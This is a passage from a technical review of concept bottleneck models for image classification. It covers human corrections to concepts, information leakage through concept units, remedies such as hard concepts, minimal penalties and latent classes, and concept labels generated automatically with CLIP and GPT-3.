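On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy, though joint training recovered most of the loss. The concept units got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

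Correcting two concepts lowered the error on the knee task from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird task needed corrections to several groups of attributes, partly because the experiment chose the groups at random. On both tasks, corrections helped independently trained models most, as expected from how their heads were trained.

Corrections don't help every model. With λ lowered to 0.01 on the knee task, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the units no longer matched their labels closely. A linear head benefited less from corrections than a three-layer one, though the two were similarly accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. On the bird task, feeding probabilities instead of logits to the jointly trained head made corrections work better but raised the uncorrected error from 19.9% to 22.4%.

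The labels make these gains look larger than a real user would see. For birds, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. A "true" attribute therefore describes the typical member of the species rather than the bird in the photograph, and reveals more about which species it is. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, and they counted an attribute as present only if that part of the bird was visible. The knee labels have a similar problem. Radiologists assessed eight of the ten concepts only in patients whose arthritis reached a certain grade in either knee at some visit, and the dataset's users filled in zeros for everyone else. A nonzero correction therefore reveals something about the patient's grade beyond what the X-ray shows.

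In another test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then changed which background went with each species in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the bottleneck models 48–50%. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds and is harder to confuse with any one of them. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit might not extend to other concepts or other changes in the data.

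### Hard concepts

A concept's predicted probability can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a model whose concepts include "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If the encoder gives "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs, the head can use that difference to distinguish them. *Hard* bottleneck models prevent this by passing only zeros and ones to the head. The paper's own model draws 200 sets of binary concepts according to the encoder's probabilities, runs the head on each and averages the outputs to make a prediction.

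But a zero or one can't represent uncertainty, which is sometimes informative. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a task in which the concept is impossible to determine for one of two classes, so uncertainty identifies that class. A head given probabilities was right 99.7% of the time, but rounding them to 0 or 1 reduced this to 52%, about chance. Lockhart and colleagues then ran the encoder repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each prediction and averaged the results. This brought accuracy back to 95%.

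Havasi and colleagues measured 79.5% accuracy on the bird dataset for a hard model and 82.7% for the best model that used probabilities. The hard model had a two-layer head and the others had a linear one, so the gap might be wider if all the models had the same type of head.

### Concept embeddings

Hard concepts make another problem worse, which is that a list of labelled concepts rarely contains everything the task needs. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, address it by giving each concept a vector instead of a number:

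1. From the input, compute two vectors for each concept, *c*⁺ for when it is present and *c*⁻ for when it is absent.
2. Use both vectors to estimate the probability *p* that the concept is present.
3. Pass the mixture *pc*⁺ + (1 − *p*)*c*⁻ to the head, along with the mixtures for all the other concepts.

To correct the concept, a person sets *p* to 1 or 0, which replaces the mixture with one of the two vectors. If the encoder's estimate was 0.1, marking the concept as present changes 0.1*c*⁺ + 0.9*c*⁻ to *c*⁺. The method makes such corrections at random during training, commonly for a quarter of the concepts, so that the head learns to respond to them.

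This makes the bottleneck much less readable. With 112 concepts and vectors of length 16, the head receives 1,792 numbers, while a person sees only the 112 probabilities. Both vectors also depend on the input, so *c*⁺ for "crest" can differ between two crested birds for reasons unrelated to their crests. Setting *p* selects between the vectors but does not correct their contents.

### Corrections that spread to other concepts

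In the cardinal example, learning that the bird has a crest should make black wings less likely, but the predicted probability of "black wings" stays at 0.1. Standard bottleneck models predict each concept separately, so a person has to correct related concepts one by one. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists one remedy, an extra network that updates all the concepts after each correction. Other designs build the dependence between concepts into the encoder.

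Havasi and colleagues use an *autoregressive* encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order, each from the input and the concepts before it. After a correction, the model draws many sets of concepts with the corrected value held fixed. It then gives more weight to the sets that make this value likely, so a correction also affects concepts earlier in the order. The encoder predicted all 112 bird attributes correctly for 81.4% of photographs, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary hard model, and accuracy on species rose from 79.5% to 81.7%. But predicting the concepts in order made one pass through the bird data take 83 seconds instead of 51, and one pass through a hospital dataset, with a much smaller network, take 173 seconds instead of 27.

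*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) models all concept logits with one multivariate normal distribution. When a correction changes one logit by *d*, the expected value of another changes by *d* times their covariance divided by the variance of the corrected logit. For example, if the logit for "crest" has a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.5 with the logit for "black wings", raising the "crest" logit from −1.4 to 2.0 lowers the expected "black wings" logit by 1.7.

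The covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of concepts, so it takes many parameters and much computation when there are many concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) counted 104 million parameters for a 900-concept layer that predicts a matrix for each image, compared with 231,000 for a hard layer. Correcting ten concepts in 512 images took 1.2 seconds instead of 2 milliseconds. When a person marks a concept as "present", the model must also turn that into a specific logit before it can update the other concepts, and a large jump in an uncertain concept can push related ones the wrong way. Park found that the first few corrections lowered the stochastic model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of everyday images.

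Park's own design, from November 2026, replaces the normal distribution with a set of *latent classes*, each a typical combination of concepts that the model learns without names. Concepts are independent within a class, and the encoder gives the probability π*ₖ* of each class *k* for the image. Suppose that two classes resemble a cardinal and a tanager:

| | Probability of the class | Crest | Black wings |
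|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal-like | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Tanager-like | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Before any correction, the probability of black wings is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66. If a person reports a crest, Bayes' rule multiplies each class's probability by its probability of having a crest, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The probability of the cardinal-like class rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, and the probability of black wings falls to 0.26. The update is exact and takes a few milliseconds even with 900 concepts.

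On CUB, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised this model's accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for the hard one. However, the CUB labels suit the design unusually well, because Park used the majority-vote labels of Koh and colleagues, which give every image of a species the same attributes, and allowed up to 200 latent classes for the 200 species. When labels varied from image to image, the model's average accuracy over a series of corrections was only 1.5 percentage points above the stochastic model's on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 points above it on CIFAR-100.

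Park also simulated mistaken users by reversing 20% of their answers. When the models accepted every answer, the latent class model did no better than the others on CUB, averaging about 82%. Once it allowed for the error rate, it could discount answers that didn't fit the rest, and its average rose to 93.7%. This adjustment requires a good estimate of how often users are wrong.

The latent classes also have drawbacks. Training takes longer as their number grows, and they need good starting values, which Park gets by grouping the training images by their concept labels. When 70% of the labels were missing, the stochastic model was more accurate on birds, at 67.3% compared with 65.6% for the latent class model.

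### Side channels

A *side channel*, an extra path from the input to the head, is a more direct way to supply what the concepts miss. Koh and colleagues considered one but noted that it may carry its own version of a concept, which stays in place when a person corrects the named unit. Zabounidis and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be in the random-concept test described earlier, where a bird classifier kept nearly all its accuracy without correct concepts.

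Havasi and colleagues nevertheless found that corrections worked about as well with a side channel as without one, except for the first one or two groups of bird attributes. Their training method probably explains the difference. The head learns from the true concepts and a side channel of up to 100 unnamed binary units, so the side channel only needs to supply information the true concepts lack. They also train a small network to predict the unnamed units from the named concepts, which lets the model answer without the side channel when a full explanation matters more than accuracy.

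The same small network helps estimate how complete the concepts are:

*C* = *I*(*y*; *c*) / *I*(*y*; *c*, *x*)

Here *I* is mutual information, so *C* is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain. A score of 1 means that the input adds no information about the answer beyond what the concepts contain. On birds, the score reached 1 before accuracy peaked for a head given the true concepts. Havasi and colleagues suggest that some labels describe things the photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. A correction can therefore add new information as well as fix a mistake.

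Marcou and colleagues let corrections reach the side channel by extending the stochastic model's normal distribution to cover 20 unnamed units as well as the concepts. Correcting a concept then also shifts any unnamed unit that is correlated with it. An added loss penalises wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values. They report higher accuracy than competing models when the concept set is incomplete, for example with 22 bird attributes instead of 112, while corrections remain effective. The unnamed units must depend on the concepts enough to respond to corrections, but not so strongly that they add little information. Even then, the head's answer depends partly on units that nobody can interpret.

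### Accuracy of recent models

Park compared most of these designs on CUB with the same encoder, a ResNet-18. The last column averages the accuracy over a full series of corrections, from none to all 112 attributes:

| Design | Accuracy without corrections | Average accuracy during corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities passed to the head | 67.5% | not given |
| Hard | 67.3% | 96.0% |
| Autoregressive | 69.2% | not given |
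| Concept embeddings | 69.6% | 87.5% |
| Stochastic | 69.9% | 98.0% |
| Latent class | 72.4% | 99.3% |
| Concept embeddings with latent classes | 71.1% | 99.3% |

Park took the autoregressive result from earlier work and trained the concept embedding models without random corrections, which probably lowered their score in the last column. Adding latent classes reversed most of the drop.

These accuracies are lower than the 80.1% that Koh and colleagues reached in 2020 with a different encoder, Inception-v3. Havasi and colleagues reached 82.7% with that encoder in 2022, matching the 82.5% of the original network without concept labels. The choice of encoder can matter far more than the design of the bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, the accuracy of Park's latent class model rose from 40.0% with a small convolutional encoder to 65.5% with CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. The hard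 model improved almost as much, from 38.0% to 62.0%. The concept labels for these images also came from CLIP, which may have made them easier for its encoder to predict.

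## Why a concept unit can carry more than its concept

Suppose a bottleneck model has to distinguish two species of bird, and its only concept is "wings". Both species have wings, so the concept is useless for the task. But the encoder outputs 0.90 for the first species and 0.99 for the second. A person reads both values as "wings", which is correct, but the unit also leaks the species, because the head can use the difference between the values to identify every bird.

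The training loss does little to prevent this. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the encoder gives to the true label:

| Species | "Wings" unit | Concept loss | Logit | Logit minus 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.2 | −1.2 |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

A head that takes the logit as input can subtract 3.4 and multiply the result by a large weight. This lowers the task loss from 0.69, the loss when two species are given equal probability, to almost zero. The concept loss for the first species is higher by 0.095, but joint training multiplies that by λ. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used a λ of 0.01 for bird photographs. At that value, the higher concept loss adds less than 0.001 to the joint loss.

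The concept loss rewards a unit for making its concept easy to recover, and no other term penalises the unit for encoding other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a unit could in principle encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu and colleagues exposed leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single concept. They used the knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues and compared each model with a head that received the true concept labels. For one of the ten concepts, the errors in the predicted grade were:

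| Training | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True labels given to the head | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model predicted the grade almost as well with one concept unit as with ten, although that concept's true label predicted it poorly. The unit must therefore have carried much of the information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested that only independent training might work as intended. But their results hint at a wider problem, because sequential training, in which the encoder never sees the grades, did at least as well as the true label for each of the ten concepts.

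A month later, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage does not require joint training. They trained an encoder to recognise the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using only images of other digits, so both labels were always "no". They then froze it and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones. The true labels don't help with this task, but the head was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

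The cause is that a probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with four groups of points, here reduced to their heights. The concept is whether a point lies above zero, and the unit's value is the sigmoid of its height:

| Group | Height | True concept | Unit's value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
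| B | −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

The true concept gives no information about the answer, but the unit's value identifies all four groups. In the full experiment, where the groups are scattered, a head given the probabilities was 86% accurate, and rounding them to 0 or 1 reduced its accuracy to 50%. In a version of the digit task, rounding also reduced accuracy, from 67% to 50%.

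Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing from the list. They generated data from three independent numbers, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. A jointly trained model with units for the signs of only two numbers reached an AUROC of 0.999. A model given only the true signs of those two numbers could reach at most 0.875. Each unit also predicted the third number's sign, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

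Giving the model a spare unit did not reliably solve the problem. Across runs, the spare unit predicted the missing sign with an AUROC of 0.4 ± 0.4. This average can understate how informative the unit was, because a unit with an AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, but its activation is lower when the concept is present. However, the spare unit sometimes also held information about the two named concepts, so it did not separate the three concepts.

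### Concept predictions from the wrong part of the image

A concept unit can also predict its concept correctly from the wrong evidence. In Margeloiu and colleagues' bird models, the saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training too. They caution that saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by blacking out parts of the image. In bird photographs, covering the relevant body part changed a concept's predicted probability by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. The gap was wider for everyday objects, where the changes were 0.144 and 0.095 respectively.

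Correlated labels are a likely cause. If the only red fruit in a dataset is the cherry, "red" and "round" always occur together, and the encoder can't learn from the labels which is which. The bird labels are an extreme case because every bird of a species gets the same attributes, so the encoder can often infer the tail's attributes from the head. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that concept predictors use the right regions when concepts don't always occur together in the training data.

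Results from Raman and colleagues' synthetic images support this. Each image contained triangles or squares in fixed places, and the shape in each place was independent of the others. Covering the relevant shape changed a standard model's prediction by 0.500, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.052. But independent concepts don't guarantee the right behaviour. Raman and colleagues could completely reverse the same model's predictions by searching for the most disruptive change outside the relevant region. Concept embedding models resisted this search somewhat better, but covering the wrong shape changed their predictions by 0.355, almost as much as covering the right one (0.380).

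Inferring a concept from the wrong part of the input is a separate fault from leakage. A unit that infers the tail's colour from the head and outputs only 0 or 1 may carry no information beyond its concept, but it will still fail on a bird with an unusually coloured tail, which is when a person would most want to read the unit.

### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Almudévar and colleagues add the missing penalty to the loss. An ordinary concept bottleneck model raises *I*(*z*ⱼ; *c*ⱼ), the mutual information between a concept *c*ⱼ and the value *z*ⱼ of its unit. Their *minimal* concept bottleneck model also lowers *I*(*z*ⱼ; *x* | *c*ⱼ), the information that the unit carries about the input *x* beyond what the concept provides. If that quantity is zero, the unit carries only information about its concept.

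Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so the method minimises an upper bound. It tries to predict the unit's value from the concept label alone and penalises the error:

*L* = *L*(answer) + β Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(concept) + γ Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)²

For a yes-or-no concept, the target *t*ⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the example of the two species, the logits 2.2 and 4.6 would have penalties of 0.6 and 2.5. Both penalties are zero only if the two species get the same logit, 3.

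The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit before passing it to the head. The two targets are six standard deviations apart, so the head can still tell them apart. The noise would mostly hide a difference of 0.1 between two species, and a difference large enough to detect would increase the penalty more.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose properties of the images that had no unit of their own. They trained one classifier to predict such a property *n* from the concept labels and another to predict it from the labels and the units together. The *uncertainty reduction ratio* is

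URR = [*H*(*n* | *c*) − *H*(*n* | *c*, *z*)] / *H*(*n*)

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose that a property is equally likely to take either of two values, which is one bit of uncertainty, and that the labels don't help to predict it. If the units reduce the uncertainty to 0.82 bits, the ratio is 18%.

One test used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a coloured room. The task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts were the object's colour and size. Almudévar and colleagues filtered the images so that these concepts, together with the floor and wall colours, determined the shape. The floor and wall colours were therefore relevant to the task but had no units. On CIFAR-10, the set of everyday images, the units covered 64 of 143 attributes, and the researchers checked the units for leaked information about the rest.

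| Model | Leaked, Shapes3D | Accuracy, Shapes3D | Leaked, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Bottleneck model | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Concept embeddings | 15.8% | 100% | 27.2% | 73.1% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 21.8% | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62.3% |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
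| Minimal, strict penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The fall from 100% to 30% on Shapes3D is what a working bottleneck should produce. An object's colour and size do not determine its shape, so a head that receives only those two concepts has to guess among four shapes. The stochastic model, whose head receives only zeros and ones, reached the same level. All the models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy, so neither concept accuracy nor task accuracy would have revealed that the ordinary bottleneck model got its answers through leakage.

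The weak penalty left only 2.5% of the information about the floor and wall, but accuracy stayed at 100%, probably because the units leaked the shape directly. Knowing the shape narrows down the colours of the floor and wall only a little, so this leak barely raises the ratio. A low ratio therefore doesn't show that the head has stopped using leaked information.

On CIFAR-10, even the strict penalty barely reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues say that leakage is hard to remove completely when images vary a lot, and that success depends on the encoder's capacity. The encoder predicted only about 85% of the concept labels correctly. When a unit's value falls between "yes" and "no", it depends on other features of the image, and the penalty can't remove that dependence unless recognition improves. The strict penalty was also a tenth as strong on CIFAR-10 (γ = 0.5) as on Shapes3D (γ = 5),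 so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Units also retain information that is useless for the task. In Shapes3D, an object's orientation does not affect its shape, but knowing the values of the bottleneck model's units reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%. In every minimal model, this reduction was zero because the task loss did not counteract the penalty.

### How leakage spoils corrections

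In the two-species example, suppose a photograph shows the first species. The "wings" logit is 2.2, and the head gives the right answer. A birdwatcher then confirms that the bird has wings. Following the usual rule, the software sets the unit to the 95th percentile of its training values, say 4.6, and the answer changes to the second species. The concept prediction and the birdwatcher were both right, but the correction made the model's answer wrong because it overwrote the information about species that the unit also carried.

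Almudévar and colleagues found that in ordinary bottleneck models, the error sometimes rose as they corrected more concepts. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections, especially while some concepts remained uncorrected. Minimal models also make it clear what value to enter, because the target for a present concept is always 3. On a set of animal photographs where all the models leaked little, they responded to corrections about equally well.

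### Measures of leakage

The uncertainty reduction ratio requires labels for properties that the model has no units for, which real projects seldom have. Other measures use only the concept labels and the units. The *Oracle Impurity Score* measures whether a unit predicts other concepts better than its own concept's true label does. It comes from the comparison by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues that also tested whitened axes, and Almudévar and colleagues call it the Oracle Information Score. Its companion, the *Niche Impurity Score*, detects information about a concept that is spread over several units. *Disentanglement* scores measure whether each unit captures at most one concept, but they don't account for concepts that are correlated in the data.

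Almudévar and colleagues ranked their models by each score and compared these rankings with the ranking by uncertainty reduction ratio. Across the five datasets, the rank correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 for the Oracle score and, in magnitude, from 0.43 to 0.99 for disentanglement. The Oracle score is therefore a usable guide for choosing the strength of the penalty, although each correlation was calculated from only a few models.

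*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) separates leakage about the answer from leakage about other concepts. Its concepts-task score measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true label does. Its interconcept score makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, and that both groups have to estimate these quantities because they can't be calculated exactly for units with continuous values.

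A leakage score near zero can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for four designs. For leakage about the answer, a standard bottleneck model scored 0.052, concept embeddings scored 0.098, and an energy-based model, which rates how well concepts and answers fit together, scored 0.002. The energy-based model scored low because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image, so its concepts didn't explain the answer. On Shapes3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that the same type of model retained 47.1% of the information about the floor and wall, more than an ordinary network.

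Park tested whole models by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. Shuffling preserves the labels' frequencies and their correlations with one another but removes their relation to the images, so a head that relies on the meaning of the concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Park's latent class model passed. A model that learned its concepts without human labels failed badly because its head predicted the class from the exact strength of each concept's activation.

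### Other remedies

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, also limit information, but they penalise everything that the concept layer carries about the input. For a single unit, that total splits into two parts:

*I*(*z*ⱼ; *x*) = *I*(*z*ⱼ; *c*ⱼ) + *I*(*z*ⱼ; *x* | *c*ⱼ)

The first part is the concept and the second is the excess. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the excess, while Galliamov and colleagues penalise both and rely on the rest of the loss to preserve the concept. Their objective also rewards the layer for carrying information about the answer, whether or not that information belongs to any concept, so it does less to discourage the kind of leakage that raised accuracy on Shapes3D.

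Accuracy tended to rise. For a jointly trained model on the bird photographs, it rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, while the Oracle score fell from 4.7 to 2.0. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to about 85% on a varied set of objects and hardly changed on animal photographs. An independently trained model with hard concepts leaked almost as much as before; its score fell only from 3.8 to 3.6.

It is unclear why the method works. Galliamov and colleagues tried six penalty strengths, with inconclusive results. They also found that ordinary bottleneck models sometimes carried less information about the input than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty should achieve. They explain this by saying that ordinary models compress indiscriminately and lose useful features, whereas penalised models compress selectively. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

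Hard concepts are a simpler remedy, because zeros and ones cannot represent the difference between 0.90 and 0.99. However, they protect only what the head receives. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, the underlying units of the stochastic model leaked about as much as those of an ordinary bottleneck. The researchers count this as a failure of interpretability, but it matters only to someone who reads the raw values instead of the zeros and ones passed to the head.

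The details of the rounding matter, however. When Lockhart and colleagues averaged the probabilities from repeated runs of the encoder without rounding them first, the head was again right 84% of the time on the four groups of points. Mahinpei and colleagues add that many hard concepts together can describe an input in surprising detail, even if each is a random, meaningless division of the data.

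### When leakage is harmless

Penalties and hard concepts both cost accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. On this account, leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the parts of the representation that a correction leaves alone contain all the information about the answer that the concepts lack.
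- **Localisation:** what a concept says about the answer sits in the part that a correction overwrites, so no copy stays behind elsewhere.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. One test used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes and a side channel of 500 unnamed units. The model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without a side channel, and it detected the concepts about as well. Correcting concepts raised its accuracy further.

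Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two heads used the concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species belonged to the same concepts in both models. The overlap was 4.5 between two leak-free models trained from different random starts, and only 2.0 without the added loss. This is decent evidence that the head uses the named concepts sensibly. But hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the unnamed units must account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Reading the 22 concepts will often not be enough to learn why the model chose one species over another.

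Espinosa Zarlenga replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that a leak-free model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because a reader can see everything a leak-free model's answer depends on, even though that answer may often be wrong.

The claim that these two conditions make corrections safe soon needed revision. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The conditions describe where the information is, but they don't constrain how the head responds when one part changes and another stays the same. Suppose an unnamed unit marks the photographs in which the encoder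 misjudges the crest, and the head has learned to reverse the "crest" value in those cases. If a person corrects that value, the head will still reverse it.

The added loss covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, which few users would do. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With the added loss, correcting all 50 helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no corrections.

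A second penalty applies to any increase in the task loss when one more concept is corrected after a random set of others. Adding it reduced the share of harmful correction orders to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. It also cut the worst average increase in loss during the corrections from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Even 0.0054 is small, so partial corrections in these models often did harm, but not severe harm. Both loss figures are averages over many photographs, and a correction that has little effect on average can still change the answer for a particular bird.

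## Concept labels supplied by language and vision models

A concept bottleneck model needs a label for every concept on every training example. CUB, with 5,900 training photographs and 112 attributes, needs about 660,000 labels. Labelling ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, for a few thousand concepts would take billions of labels. Knab and colleagues note that fully labelled datasets are rare. They also distinguish choosing the concepts from detecting them in each input. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used language and vision models trained for other purposes to do both.

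### The automatic pipeline

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built bottleneck models without any human concept labels, in four steps:

1. Ask GPT-3, a language model, to list each class's most important features, the things people usually see around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Delete long phrases, near-synonyms, near-copies of class names and concepts that match no training image well.
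2. Use CLIP to turn each image into one vector and each concept's name into another. Their dot product is the image's score for that concept.
3. Run the images through a frozen network and fit a linear layer to its activations, with one unit per concept. Each unit's values should follow CLIP's scores for its concept.
4. Fit a linear head that predicts the class from these units, with a penalty that leaves only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

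For the third step, let *q* be a unit's values on all the training images and *p* be CLIP's scores for its concept. Both lists are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and training then maximises the cosine similarity between *q*³ and *p*³, where each entry is cubed separately. Cubing turns a 3 into 27 but leaves a 1 unchanged, so the fit depends mainly on the images with the most extreme scores. Oikarinen and colleagues then dropped any unit whose similarity on held-out images was below 0.45.

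The model was the first bottleneck model to work at the scale of ImageNet. It used 4,505 concepts there and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network and 74.4% for that network with a sparse head. On CUB, it reached 74.3%, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

The head's sparsity also made some mistakes easy to correct by hand. Oikarinen and colleagues found photographs that the model misclassified despite plausible concept values, and manually changed ten of the head's weights. Among 500 validation images from the affected classes, this corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. The edits show that the head uses these units, but they don't establish that each unit detects the concept it is named after.

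### Where the labels come from

The four main designs all keep the original network frozen, but they differ in what supplies the concept labels and in what they train:

| Design | Source of the labels | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, from images | People, on a separate dataset | A classifier for each concept, then the head |
| Post-hoc, from text | CLIP's vector for the concept's name | The head only |
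| Label-free | CLIP's score for each image and concept | A concept layer, then the head |
| Vision-language-guided | An object detector's yes-or-no labels | A concept layer, then the head |

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced two versions of the model it is named after. The first uses concept activation vectors, each fitted to 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The second replaces each vector with CLIP's text vector for a word such as "stripes", so it needs no example images, but it works only if the frozen network is CLIP's image encoder. The words come from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

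On CIFAR-100, CLIP's image encoder with an ordinary linear classifier was 70.1% accurate. The post-hoc model reached 52.0% with 170 concepts from labelled images and 60.0% with 527 from text. The label-free model reached 65.1% with 824. The number of concepts may therefore have contributed as much to the better results as their quality did.

A few well-chosen concepts can be enough, though. A post-hoc model using eight concepts that dermatologists use almost matched the original network on one set of skin lesions, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.963. On a second set, the AUROC fell from 0.821 to 0.736, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a match there too. These concepts came from labelled images, and CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms such as "blue whitish veil".

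To recover lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second classifier that reads the network's activations directly. This *hybrid* model reached 69.1% on CIFAR-100 with the text concepts, but the second classifier lets information bypass those concepts. They also trained models on misleading images, such as photographs of tables that always included a dog. Removing the weight from "dog" to "table" and rescaling the other weights raised accuracy on tables without dogs. Over ten such cases, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0% in the plain model but only from 65.7% to 71.3% in the hybrid, whose second classifier could still respond to misleading features such as the dog.

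### Labels from an object detector

CLIP's scores are an unreliable basis for concept labels. Park notes that they may not reflect what an individual image contains. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) describes an earlier study of a bottleneck built from these scores. The head relied on irrelevant concepts, and its agreement with the true concept labels was very low, sometimes close to 0%. Some of GPT-3's concepts, such as "loud music", are not visible.

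*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaced the scores with labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects in an image from a written description. A language model again proposes concepts for each class. The detector then looks for the concepts of the image's class, and a concept counts as present if the detector draws a box around it with enough confidence. The method drops any concept that never gets a box, which removes many concepts that aren't visible in images. The concept layer also trains on images cropped to a single box, labelled with that box's concept alone.

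Restricting the search to the image's own class can make a concept's label depend on the class as well as on what the image shows. Suppose two bird species both have a curved beak, but the language model lists "curved beak" only for the first. The detector never looks for it in photographs of the second species, so they all get the label "absent". The unit can then fit its labels best by recognising the first species instead of the beak. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, identify these class-dependent labels as a source of leakage.

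### Why meaningless concepts work

De Santis and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Yan and colleagues that a bottleneck model can be about as accurate with random words as with real concepts. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) examined random words in a different setting, where CLIP classifies images directly from written descriptions.

In a bottleneck model, the result follows from simple algebra. Suppose that a network has two neurons and recognises dogs by the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂. Two concept units with arbitrary weights compute

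*a* = 2*h*₁ + *h*₂  *b* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Then (2*a* − *b*)/3 = *h*₁ + *h*₂, so a head that weights *a* by 2/3 and *b* by −1/3 recognises dogs exactly as before. Naming the units "magistrate" and "emperor" does not change this result.

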